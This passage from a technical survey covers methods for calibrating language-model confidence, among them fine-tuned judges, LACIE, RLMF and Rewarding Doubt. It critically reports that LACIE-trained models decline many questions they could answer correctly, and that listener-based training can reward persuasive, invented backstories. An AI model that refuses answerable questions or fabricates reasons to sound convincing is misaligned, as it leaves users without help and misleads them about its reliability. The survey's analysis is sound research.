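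The method works with far fewer than 20,000 examples. Kapoor and colleagues retrained the judges for three chat models on smaller samples, down to 200 graded answers, and tested them on open-ended MMLU. About 1,000 examples were enough to beat the untrained judge and the sampling method. More examples helped further, but the gains shrank after about 5,000.

### Transfer to new subjects, formats and tasks

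The training data contained almost no social science, yet LoRA + Prompt did about as well on social science questions as on other subjects. When trained on multiple-choice answers and tested on open-ended ones, it outperformed even a frozen probe trained on open-ended answers. A frozen probe trained on multiple-choice answers did not transfer well to open-ended ones. Transfer from open-ended to multiple-choice answers was easier.

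Some questions have no known answer, and a good judge should give low confidence to any answer offered for them. On SelfAware, a dataset of answerable and unanswerable questions, the trained judge gave the unanswerable ones lower confidence than the untrained judge did. The trained judge's probabilities for the answerable questions were well calibrated.

Programming was a harder test, because the training data included no code. The models wrote solutions to 62 easy problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, and a solution counted as correct if it passed every test case. Calibration did not transfer reliably:

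| Model | Solutions correct | ECE, untrained judge | ECE, LoRA + Prompt | AUROC, untrained judge | AUROC, LoRA + Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 3.2% | 41.0% | 46.4% | 56.9% | 80.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 27.4% | 70.2% | 21.4% | 66.2% | 85.1% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 21.0% | 52.7% | 56.1% | 47.1% | 70.2% |

Training improved the ranking for all three models, but it improved calibration for only one and made it slightly worse for the other two. The sample is also very small. LLaMA-2 solved two of the 62 problems, so its AUROC depends on where those two solutions ranked. Still, the ranking carried over better than the probabilities, as it did with Kadavath and colleagues' classifier. A new kind of task therefore again needs some graded answers to refit the temperature.

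### What the judge learns

Like a probe, a fine-tuned judge could do well just by recognising difficult questions. Kapoor and colleagues compare this to guessing how likely a friend is to make a mistake in a foreign language by recognising the language and looking up her past error rate in it.

To test for this shortcut, they replaced the model's answers in the training data with incorrect options but kept the questions and the labels for whether the original answers were correct. The judge could then learn only which questions the model tended to get right. It did about as well as the frozen probe, so question difficulty accounts for a good part of what such judges detect. But it did much worse than a judge trained on the real answers, which must therefore also use how well the answer fits the question.

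Another experiment replaced the model's hidden states with sentence embeddings, vectors that a separate model computes to represent the meaning of a text. On open-ended MMLU, classifiers trained on embeddings from OpenAI or from sBERT, a small open model, did about as well as the frozen last-layer probe. The embedding models had no access to the internals of the model that wrote the answer, so the probe seems to have used little beyond the content of the text. Similarly, a BERT classifier matched the full one in Mielke and colleagues' work on BlenderBot. LoRA + Prompt did much better than the probe and the embedding classifiers, possibly because it made better use of the language model's knowledge of the subject.

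### Does the judge need access to the answering model?

Kapoor and colleagues found a counterexample to self-knowledge, the idea that a model's internals contain information about its own correctness that no outsider has. Many researchers have used this idea to explain results like those above, and Kadavath and colleagues leaned towards it. It implies that a model should be the best judge of its own answers, but Mistral 7B, trained to judge LLaMA-2 7B's answers, had a higher AUROC than LLaMA-2 7B trained to judge its own.

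However, this result does not rule out self-knowledge. Mistral 7B is the stronger model, and a model that can answer a question correctly can spot a wrong answer without any information about how another model produced it. LLaMA may have had private information about its own answers that helped less than Mistral's better knowledge of the subject.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *Generalized Correctness Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether each model's MMLU answers were correct. When the judges could see the answers, Qwen judged both models better than Llama did. Qwen is also better at MMLU, answering 83.5% of questions correctly against Llama's 78.3%. Xiao and colleagues then hid the answers, so that the judges had to predict success from the question alone and knowing the right answer helped less. Llama and Qwen then predicted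 Llama's success about equally well, with 77.6% and 78.2% of their predictions correct.

The tie is weaker evidence than it looks because Llama answers about 78% of the questions correctly, so a judge that always predicted success would have been right about as often as either model. A ranking measure such as AUROC would be more informative here than accuracy. Xiao and colleagues do report similar patterns for other model families and for untrained judges, though.

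Their more practical result is that one judge can serve many models. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on graded answers from eight models, giving it the name of the answering model each time, and compared this general judge with specialists. Each specialist was also a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, but it learned from the answers of a single model. The last two models in the table contributed nothing to the general judge's training:

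| Answering model | Specialist: AUROC / ECE | General judge: AUROC / ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.857 / 0.017 | 0.890 / 0.023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.811 / 0.037 | 0.865 / 0.029 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.835 / 0.035 | 0.867 / 0.021 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.853 / 0.026 | 0.876 / 0.017 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.876 / 0.022 | 0.877 / 0.029 |

The general judge was trained on about eight times as many graded answers as each specialist, which probably explains part of its lead. But it also ranked answers as well as or better than the specialists for two models whose answers were not in its training data, one of them much larger than the judge. Removing the answering model's name from training made little difference, lowering the AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847 in a version where the judge was given only the question and the chosen option. The wording of the answer mattered more, since judges given the full response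 did better than judges given only the chosen letter.

The general judge transferred less well to a new dataset than to a new model. When Xiao and colleagues moved it from MMLU to trivia questions, it matched the AUROC of a specialist trained on trivia (0.896), but its ECE was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the specialist. Rescaling with 5% of the trivia data reduced the ECE to 0.031.

*Masked by Consensus* provides the best evidence for self-knowledge and shows how agreement between models can hide it. Ashuach and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using hidden states from the end of the question. These hidden states came either from the model itself or from another model that read the same question. On full test sets, the model's own hidden states had no consistent advantage. But the paired models, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters,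 were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. A probe on Gemma's hidden states can therefore predict Llama's success by predicting Gemma's.

To remove this overlap, they tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own hidden states now gave better predictions than the other model's in all nine combinations of model and dataset. This advantage appeared around layers 10 to 15 and grew with depth, which would make sense if it reflects whether the model has retrieved a particular fact. There was no such advantage in mathematics, and on one set of school problems the other models' hidden states were usually better. The difficulty of a mathematical problem may depend mostly on its structure, which any competent model can assess.

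The advantage on factual questions is real but small. In a follow-up that added a 32-billion-parameter model to the comparison, the gains for the three smaller models ranged from 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers. The reported figures imply that even the own-model probes had an AUROC below 0.6 on these questions, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The probes' inputs also did not include an answer, so the experiment shows that a model has some private information about whether it will succeed, but not how much that information would add to a fine-tuned judge that is given the finished answer.

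Researchers have asked the same question about other kinds of self-knowledge, with mostly negative results. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, 2025) tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction. A model's replies to questions about language predicted its own word probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) had models predict how they would behave in nine evaluations, for example under pressure to lie. Their predictions correlated with their behaviour at only 0.04. Seeing the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking the models about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves gave 0.28.

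Training does not clearly change this. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two models were trained on the same data to predict how one of them would respond to altered prompts, and neither predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found that models had no consistent advantage in explaining their own behaviour. A stronger Qwen model could explain Llama's behaviour better than Llama could, although one other pair of models did show such an advantage on one task.

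*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by contrast, found that a model's explanation of its own answer was more useful for predicting what it would do next than an explanation by a model from another family that had given the same answer. This held in every family tested. Some of the advantage may come from access to the reasoning that preceded the answer, but the effect also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which do not reason at length before answering. These studies concern behaviour rather than correctness, so they bear on confidence only indirectly.

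The judge's knowledge of the subject and its supply of graded examples seem to matter more for judging finished answers than access to the answering model's internals. Someone who uses a commercial model with hidden internals can therefore train an open model to judge its answers. A developer with access to the internals may gain a little on factual questions by using them as well.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) scores answers without using graded answers. A second model reads the answer once, without generating any text, and the method computes a score from that model's output probabilities. Converting the score into a calibrated percentage still requires some graded answers.

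### Do people use the confidence scores?

Kapoor and colleagues also tested whether better confidence scores change what people do. They recruited 181 participants in the United States through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, and assigned about 20 to each version of the experiment. Each participant answered 60 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In most versions, the screen highlighted an answer from an AI model, and in some it also showed a confidence score. The score came from the untrained judge, from LoRA + Prompt or from a random number generator.

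Participants who saw scores from LoRA + Prompt agreed with the model more often when its confidence was high and less often when it was low. Random scores had no such effect. The untrained judge's scores were so close together that participants could learn little from them. The experiment revealed the correct answer after each question, so participants could check whether the scores were worth following, which may be why they ignored the random ones.

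Better scores did not clearly lead to better answers, since average accuracy was about the same with all three kinds of score. The participants who did worst benefited most. Comments at the end of the study suggest that people set their own cut-offs. One became sceptical below 50%, while another was comfortable with anything above 40%. The lower cut-off can be sensible on a four-option question, because random guessing is right only 25% of the time.

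Kapoor and colleagues first used GPT-3.5 answers that an earlier study had selected to be strong in three subjects and weak in mathematics. Participants accepted nearly all of them, so confidence could make little difference. For the main experiment, they switched to a weaker model, Mistral 7B Instruct.

Kapoor and colleagues call the study preliminary. With about 20 people per version, it could easily have missed a modest effect on accuracy. The questions were also hard for non-experts, and the biggest difference in performance was between having any AI help and having none. People who know more about the subject might rely on the scores differently. In ordinary use, people don't see the correct answer after each question, so confidence scores could matter more than they did here, and badly calibrated ones could do more harm.

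## Training against a simulated listener: LACIE

Participants in Kapoor and colleagues' study saw a confidence score beside each answer, but most people who use a chatbot see only the reply and judge how far to trust it by how it sounds. A firm tone, extra detail or a story about where the speaker learned the fact can make a reply sound confident, even without a number or a phrase like "I'm sure".

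LACIE (listener-aware calibration for implicit and explicit confidence) trains a model on the overall impression of confidence its replies give. A second model plays a listener who doesn't know the right answer and decides from the reply's wording alone whether to accept the answer it gives. Training favours replies that lead the listener to accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

### From ten answers to preference pairs

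Stengel-Eskin and colleagues built their training data from 10,000 questions in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. The procedure has six steps:

1. The speaker, Mistral-7B, answers each question ten times with some randomness. The prompt asks for one or two sentences that reflect how confident it is and why.
2. A follow-up prompt extracts the short answer, usually one to three words. A program marks it correct if it exactly matches one of the accepted phrasings.
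3. The program replaces the short answer in the reply with a placeholder.
4. The listener, also Mistral-7B, reads the question and the masked reply. Its prompt tells it to pretend that it knows nothing about the world and to accept or reject the answer from the phrasing alone. The probability it gives to "yes" is the probability of acceptance.
5. A reply counts as accepted if this probability is above 0.66. That is the median over the training replies, so about half of them pass.
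6. The program compares the ten replies to each question and forms preference pairs.

Masking the answer matters because the listener model could not reliably ignore its own knowledge. When the speaker and listener were the same model, the listener accepted most replies regardless of their tone. However, the masking removes only exact matches, and the published prompt has a separate slot for the final answer. Putting the real answer there would undo the masking, so it is worth checking the code before reusing the method.

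The pairs follow a fixed ordering of the four possible outcomes, where $U$ stands for how good an outcome is:

$$U(\text{right, accepted}) = U(\text{wrong, rejected}) > U(\text{right, rejected}) > U(\text{wrong, accepted})$$

One of the paper's examples asks who was the first prime minister of Australia. The answer is Edmund Barton. The table shows four possible replies. The first three are adapted from the paper, while the fourth reply and all the probabilities are invented for illustration:

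| Reply | Correct? | Probability of acceptance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm very sure that it was Edmund Barton." | Yes | 0.90 | Right, accepted |
| "Edmund Barton. Confidence: 25%." | Yes | 0.35 | Right, rejected |
| "It was Alfred Deakin. I know because I read his biography." | No | 0.85 | Wrong, accepted |
| "Maybe Henry Parkes, but I'm guessing." | No | 0.20 | Wrong, rejected |

Four replies make six possible pairs. The sure Barton and the unsure Parkes are equally good, so they form no pair. The other five are:

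- The sure Barton beats the unsure Barton, which teaches the model to sound confident when it is right.
- The unsure Parkes beats the sure Deakin, which teaches it to hedge when it is wrong.
- The sure Barton beats the sure Deakin, which teaches it to give the right answer.
- The unsure Barton beats the sure Deakin, for the same reason and because a confident error is the worst outcome.
- The unsure Parkes beats the unsure Barton.

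The last type of pair makes sense for the listener, who does better to reject a wrong answer than a right one, but it trains the speaker to prefer a wrong guess to a right one. Two of the five types favour right answers over wrong ones, so training still favours accuracy overall. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues kept 2,757 pairs of each type, or 13,785 in total. A question produces no pairs if all ten replies are right and the listener accepts them all.

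### What the model learns from the pairs

DPO then trains the speaker on these pairs. For a preferred reply $y^+$ and a dispreferred reply $y^-$, the standard DPO loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability of the reply under the model in training, $\pi_0$ is its probability under a frozen copy made before training, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more probable relative to the dispreferred one. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues ran at most 250 updates, using LoRA on a compressed copy of the model.

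LACIE is reinforcement learning only in a loose sense. DPO comes from the same mathematics as reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it trains on preferences rather than a single target text, but the preference pairs are fixed before training starts. The listener never scores the replies the model produces as it trains, so new habits, such as refusing to answer, get no feedback. The paper describes all the training replies as coming from the Mistral-7B base model, so the Llama models in the study apparently learned from Mistral's successes and mistakes.

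The ordering also doesn't require finely graded confidence. It has no numerical values, but Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used a scoring scheme with the same order in their later test with people: 1 point for accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, −0.5 for rejecting a right answer and −1 for accepting a wrong one. If an answer is right with probability $p$, accepting it earns $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ points on average, and rejecting it earns $(1-p) - 0.5p = 1 - 1.5p$. Accepting is better when $p$ is above 4/7, or about 57%.

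Under this scheme, a reply with a 60% chance of being right and one with a 99% chance should both sound convincing enough for the listener to accept. The model gets no further reward for expressing different levels of confidence in them, as it would under a proper scoring rule. LACIE therefore trains for good accept-or-reject decisions more than for strict calibration, and any improvement in ECE is a by-product.

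### Results on trivia questions

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested three base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, on 1,000 new trivia questions. They used the listener's probability of accepting an answer as the confidence score. They compared LACIE with the base model without further training and with a correctness-only version, which used DPO to prefer right answers to wrong ones and ignored the listener. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the listener accepts.

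| Model | Version | AUROC | ECE | Precision | Recall | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Untrained | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.8% |
| | Correctness-only | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 8.9% |
| | LACIE | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 25.3% |
| Llama3-8B | Untrained | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 13.2% |
| | Correctness-only | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 9.6% |
| | LACIE | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 35.4% |
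| Llama3-70B | Untrained | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 12.9% |
| | Correctness-only | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 12.2% |
| | LACIE | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 32.8% |

Before training, the replies sounded about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. LACIE raised AUROC by an average of 0.21 over the untrained models and 0.13 over models trained only for correctness, so the listener's feedback helped beyond what correctness training achieved. The ECE values are not comparable with those in other papers, because LACIE's version of the metric gives every bin equal weight and leaves out abstentions.

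The gains were less consistent for the chat versions of the models. On Llama3-8B Chat, LACIE had an AUROC of 0.72 and a precision of 0.70, while correctness-only training had 0.71 and 0.70. The main difference was recall, which was 0.83 with LACIE and 0.56 with correctness-only training.

A simple prompt was also hard to beat on the largest model, Llama3-70B. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues asked the model to state its confidence as a number, following Tian and colleagues, and used that number directly. This gave an AUROC of 0.69, against 0.70 for the chat version trained with LACIE, and better ECE (0.09 against 0.15), precision (0.83 against 0.79) and recall (0.97 against 0.87). The base version trained with LACIE ranked answers better than either, but its recall was only 0.40. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues point out that the prompted numbers were mostly close to 0% or 100%, which can produce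 a low ECE when the model is usually right. Even so, the prompt is worth trying first with a strong chat model.

### The cost of caution

The base models trained with LACIE declined to answer between 25% and 35% of the questions, although none of the training replies was a refusal. On Mistral-7B, the listener accepted fewer wrong answers (109, down from about 250), but it also accepted fewer right answers (252, down from about 370). The number of right answers it rejected rose from 115 to 173.

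Stengel-Eskin and colleagues reply that the trained model tends to decline questions it is more likely to get wrong. The untrained Mistral-7B had correctly answered 33% of the questions that the trained version declined, compared with 62% of the others. When they sampled 40 answers per question from the untrained model, it also gave a larger number of distinct answers to the declined questions, a sign that it was uncertain about them.

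That is good evidence that the model declines selectively, but it also means that a third of the declined questions had a right answer available. For Llama3-70B, the share was nearly half (47%). In one example from the paper, the untrained model correctly names "Upside Down" as a hit from Diana Ross's album *Diana*, while the trained model says that it isn't familiar with her work. It would have been more useful to give the correct answer and express uncertainty about it.

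Training hardly changed accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer. For Mistral-7B, this was 59% before training and 60% after, although overall accuracy fell from 55% to 45%. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that LACIE mainly changes how the model expresses its knowledge. The Llama chat models lost much less overall accuracy, abstaining on 8.5% of questions at 8 billion parameters and 4.6% at 70 billion.

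### Human listeners and common misconceptions

A model could learn to satisfy a simulated listener without making its confidence any easier for people to judge. To test for this, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues recruited five annotators through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They chose 100 trivia questions, half of which the untrained Mistral-7B had answered correctly, and collected replies to each from the untrained and trained models. The annotators played a trivia game in which they accepted or rejected these replies as a teammate's answers. The analysis excluded questions whose answers the annotators already knew.

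| | Untrained (79 replies) | LACIE (78 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right, rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong, accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Wrong, rejected | 10 | 24 |

People accepted 47% fewer wrong answers, down from 32 to 17, a statistically significant change. The share of wrong answers they accepted fell from 76% to 41%. Precision rose from 0.49 to 0.64. Recall changed little, from 0.84 to 0.81, which Stengel-Eskin and colleagues take as a sign that the loss of recall with the simulated listener doesn't carry over to people.

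The sample is too small to support that last claim. With the simulated listener, rejected right answers rose by half. The same increase with the human annotators would have meant 9 rejections instead of 7, a difference the test could not detect. Different annotators also judged the trained and untrained replies, and with only five people, one unusually trusting or suspicious person could shift the counts. The annotators were told that accepting a wrong answer was worse than rejecting a right one, which matches LACIE's ordering but may not match how people read a chatbot's replies. The counts also don't separate hedged answers from refusals, so some of the 24 correct rejections may have been rejections of replies such as "I don't know", which take no skill to reject.

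Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also tested the trained Mistral-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, without further training. Other models judged the replies. The truthfulness score rose from 0.27 to 0.55, while a model trained only for correctness scored 0.39. Informativeness fell from 0.99 to 0.90, because replies like "I don't know" usually count as uninformative. More of these replies could therefore explain at most about 9 of the 28 points gained in truthfulness, and the rest must come from hedging or better answers. The caution therefore transfers to new questions, but the test didn't measure whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy on them.

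### How much depends on the listener

The same Mistral-7B listener labelled the training data and scored the main test, so some of the improvement could reflect that listener's particular reactions to certain phrases. To address this, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B with Llama3-8B as the listener. AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.65, compared with 0.74 with the original listener, and ECE fell to 0.06, the lowest of any version. Precision was 0.62, about the same as with correctness-only training. The method still worked with the new listener, but about half of the gain in AUROC disappeared. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues nevertheless describe LACIE as robust to the choice of listener.

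Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, provide an outside test. They retrained LACIE on HotpotQA and had three newer chat models state their confidence as a percentage or as high, medium or low. The table shows averages over five datasets, before and after training:

| Model | ECE, percentages | AUROC, percentages | AUROC, words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.277 → 0.239 | 0.592 → 0.623 | 0.572 → 0.513 |
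| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.378 → 0.340 | 0.616 → 0.646 | 0.552 → 0.530 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.439 → 0.368 | 0.522 → 0.580 | 0.519 → 0.534 |

The percentages improved a little but stayed badly overconfident. When the models expressed confidence in words, the ranking got worse on two of the three models. This is not a direct replication, because ConfTuner is a competing method and the test measures explicit labels rather than the overall impression that LACIE trains. Still, the results suggest that a model can learn to sound appropriately confident to a listener without learning to state its confidence accurately as a number. This distinction also matters when reading other comparisons. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) lists LACIE with an AUROC of 0.72 and an ECE of 0.12, which match the listener-based results for Llama3-8B above.

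Li and colleagues also criticise LACIE for relying on a model to label replies as confident or unconfident, since its judgement is not always accurate. A cut-off at the median adds to the problem because replies with acceptance probabilities of 0.65 and 0.67 get opposite labels, although they may sound the same.

Training against a listener may also reward persuasion. The listener can't check facts, so an invented reason works as well as a true one. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, the untrained model answers correctly and adds that it remembers reading about the event in school, which cannot be true of a language model. The trained model also answers correctly, states 100% confidence, and gives as its reason "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Both replies are convincing, but neither gives evidence.

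LACIE's training could make a wrong answer more convincing when a misconception makes the model confident in it. People still accepted 17 of the 41 wrong answers in the human test. When Stengel-Eskin and colleagues labelled 100 replies by hand, though, they found that on average the trained model added more detail to right answers and hedged more on wrong ones.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They note that the invented backstories remain after training and suggest adding a penalty for them when forming the pairs. They also say that users may find the trained model's tone off-putting, and leave politeness to future work. They accept that the built-in caution won't suit applications where usefulness matters more than safety. A developer can change the ordering, for example by treating a rejected right answer as being as bad as an accepted wrong one, but would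 then need to form new pairs and retrain the model.

### Rewarding the forecasts of a simulated reader

LACIE's replies contain a single answer in one or two sentences. A longer paragraph can contain a dozen claims, each with a different chance of being right, so accepting or rejecting it as a whole makes little sense. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) instead define calibration by the forecasts a reader makes after reading the text. Suppose a doctor reads a model's note about a patient and then estimates the probability of each possible diagnosis. The note is linguistically calibrated for that doctor if the diagnoses the doctor gives 60% after reading such notes are right 60% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

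Training starts with a supervised step. Llama 2 7B writes several paragraphs on the same topic, and a larger model merges them into one, attaching a confidence to each claim based on how often it appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs name one band and 5% name another, the summary includes both with those likelihoods. Fine-tuning on these summaries teaches Llama to write a paragraph like this in a single attempt.

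Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes a new paragraph about a trivia question, and a simulated reader uses it to assign probabilities to the possible answers. The reader consists of two small fine-tuned models, one that lists the answers mentioned in the paragraph and one that gives each a probability. The main part of the reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer:

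$$R = \log f(x, z)_y$$

Here $x$ is the question, $z$ the paragraph, $y$ the true answer and $f$ the reader's forecast. A paragraph that leads the reader to put 60% on the true answer has a reward of log 0.6 = −0.51. If the reader puts only 5% on it, the reward is −3.0. Extra terms penalise drift from the fine-tuned model and forecasts that don't add up to 1.

Unlike LACIE's ordering, this reward is a proper scoring rule, so it distinguishes a 60% chance from a 99% chance. The model writes new paragraphs throughout training and gets a score for each, so this is reinforcement learning in the full sense.

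Band and colleagues compared the result with a version of Llama that they had trained by reinforcement learning for factual accuracy alone. Readers had to ignore what they already knew. The table gives the ECE of the readers' forecasts or, for biographies, of the individual claims:

| Test | Accuracy training only | Confidence, supervised step | Confidence, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
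| Trivia, human readers | 0.404 | 0.163 | 0.116 |
| Trivia, simulated reader | 0.367 | 0.166 | 0.108 |
| Science exam questions | 0.439 | 0.313 | 0.213 |
| Biomedical questions | 0.620 | 0.389 | 0.342 |
| Biographies | 0.601 | 0.301 | 0.266 |

Human readers were about 60% accurate with both fully trained models, so the improvement did not come from better answers. The comparison model expresses no doubt, so its ECE equals its error rate. Any sensible hedging would lower that ECE. The supervised step alone achieved most of the reduction in every test except science questions, where reinforcement learning contributed nearly half. On biomedical questions and biographies, the final model was still far too confident.

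The close match between simulated and human readers is encouraging, and the human test, with about 1,000 forecasts per model, is much larger than LACIE's. But Band and colleagues note that many of the model's confidence statements are plain percentages, which any reader interprets in the same way. It is still unclear whether the method would work as well for phrases like "fairly likely", which mean different things to different readers.

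### Rewarding a model's judgement of itself

Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback (RLMF) uses the model's own judgement of its work as part of the training signal, and has no listener. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues at Yale and Google Research describe the method in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026).

They also have a different main target, faithful calibration, which means that stated confidence matches the model's intrinsic confidence. They estimate intrinsic confidence from agreement among repeated samples. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in nine out of ten samples, "Sydney, 90%" is a faithful statement even though the answer is wrong, because faithful confidence reflects how often the model gives an answer, not whether the answer is correct.

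Training uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares the rewards of a group of replies to the same question. The update weights each reply by its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average. In RLMF, each sentence in a reply has its own confidence number. The reward depends mainly on whether these numbers are faithful, but also includes terms for accuracy, calibration against correctness and format.

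The new element is a question to the model about its own reply: how faithful are these confidence numbers? Let $F_{\text{gold}}$ be the share of sentences whose stated confidence is close to the intrinsic confidence, and $F_{\text{pred}}$ the model's own estimate of its faithfulness. The quality of the self-judgement is

$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{pred}} - F_{\text{gold}})^2$$

If a reply's faithfulness is above the group's average, RLMF multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by $1 + Z$. Suppose three of the four sentences in a reply are faithful, so $F_{\text{gold}}$ is 0.75. If the model estimates 0.75, the multiplier is 2, and if it estimates 0.25, the multiplier is 1.75. Training therefore favours above-average replies that the model judged accurately, but a large misjudgement lowers the multiplier only modestly.

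Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions, and tested on ten datasets. They measured faithfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect:

| Model | Version | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Untrained | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| | Standard reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| | RLMF | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
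| Qwen3 8B | Untrained | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| | Standard reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| | RLMF | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.19 |

RLMF made both models more faithful than standard reinforcement learning did, by 63% on Qwen. The Brier score, which here compares intrinsic confidence with correctness, improved on Qwen but got worse on Llama, from 0.20 to 0.26. Someone who wants to know whether an answer is right might therefore prefer the Llama model trained with standard reinforcement learning.

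It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from self-judgement. The multiplier is close to 2 whenever the model's estimate is roughly right, so RLMF also gives much more weight to faithfulness in good replies. The main comparison removes the multiplier, so it can't separate the effect of self-judgement from the effect of this extra weight. Comparing RLMF with a constant multiplier of 2 would be a fairer test.

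The choice of training questions also mattered. Liu and colleagues had each model rate how well its wording matched its confidence, then trained it on the questions with the highest and lowest ratings. When they chose questions at random instead, Qwen's accuracy fell to 0.23, less than half that of the untrained model.

A separate model rewrites the replies in ordinary language, replacing each confidence score with a suitable phrase. Human judges preferred these replies to those of an earlier supervised method in at least 95% of comparisons, on measures such as naturalness and helpfulness. As in Mielke and colleagues' chatbot, one part estimates the confidence and another puts it into words. A developer can therefore change the tone without repeating the reinforcement learning, whereas LACIE trains the tone and the judgement together.

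## Rewarding the stated confidence alone

When a model states its confidence as a number and a program can grade its answers, a formula can turn the number and the grade into a reward, without a simulated listener or the model's own evaluation of itself. *Rewarding Doubt*, by Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich, uses this kind of reward to train only the stated confidence, not the answer.

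### One round of training

Suppose the question is who composed the opera *Fidelio*. Training on this question works as follows:

1. The model answers "Beethoven".
2. The answer is now frozen. Training treats it as part of the input, like the question.
3. In a separate step, the model states its confidence as a whole number from 0 (certainly wrong) to 10 (certainly right), for example 7.
4. A program compares the answer with the accepted ones and marks it right or wrong.
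5. A formula converts the number and the grade into a reward.
6. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the model, makes well-rewarded numbers more probable and the others less.

The formula in step 5 is the logarithmic score. If $q$ is the stated number divided by 10, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases}\log q & \text{if the answer is right}\\ \log(1-q) & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

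The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so the method raises a confidence of 0 to 0.001 and lowers a confidence of 1 to 0.999. The clipped formula printed in the paper still fails for a wrong answer at full confidence, but clipping $q$ itself, as the text describes, avoids this. Bani-Harouni and colleagues also rescale the reward to run from −1 to 1, which doesn't affect which confidence earns the most reward, and give −3 for a reply in the wrong format.

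For trivia questions, the grader measures the word overlap between the answer and each accepted answer using the F1 score, which balances the share of the answer's words that match against the share of the accepted answer's words that it covers. An answer counts as right if its best score is above 0.5. If the only accepted answer were "Beethoven", the reply "Ludwig van Beethoven" would score exactly 0.5 and count as wrong. Lists of alternative phrasings make such cases rarer, but the model still learns to predict the grader's decisions, including the mistaken ones.

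### Why honesty earns the most

If an answer has a true chance $p$ of being right, the average reward for stating $q$ is

$$p\log q + (1-p)\log(1-q)$$

The slope of this curve is $p/q - (1-p)/(1-q)$, which is zero only when $q = p$. The curve bends downwards everywhere, so that point is its maximum. For a true chance of 0.7, the rewards before rescaling are:

| Stated number | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
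|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 7 | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.64 |
| 9 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |
| 10 | −0.001 | −6.91 | −2.07 |

If the model's answers are right 70% of the time, stating 9 instead of 7 raises the reward slightly when an answer is right but lowers it much more when an answer is wrong. Nobody can observe the true chance that a single answer is right, but the method only needs to know whether each answer was right or wrong. Over many similar questions, the model gets the highest average reward by stating the number closest to its actual success rate.

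The table also shows that the reward heavily penalizes an unjustified 10. A 10 earns a higher expected reward than a 9 only if the answer has about a 98% chance of being right. Stating 8 instead of 7 lowers the expected reward by just 0.03, so the reward discourages false certainty much more strongly than it separates neighbouring values.

### Why the answer stays frozen

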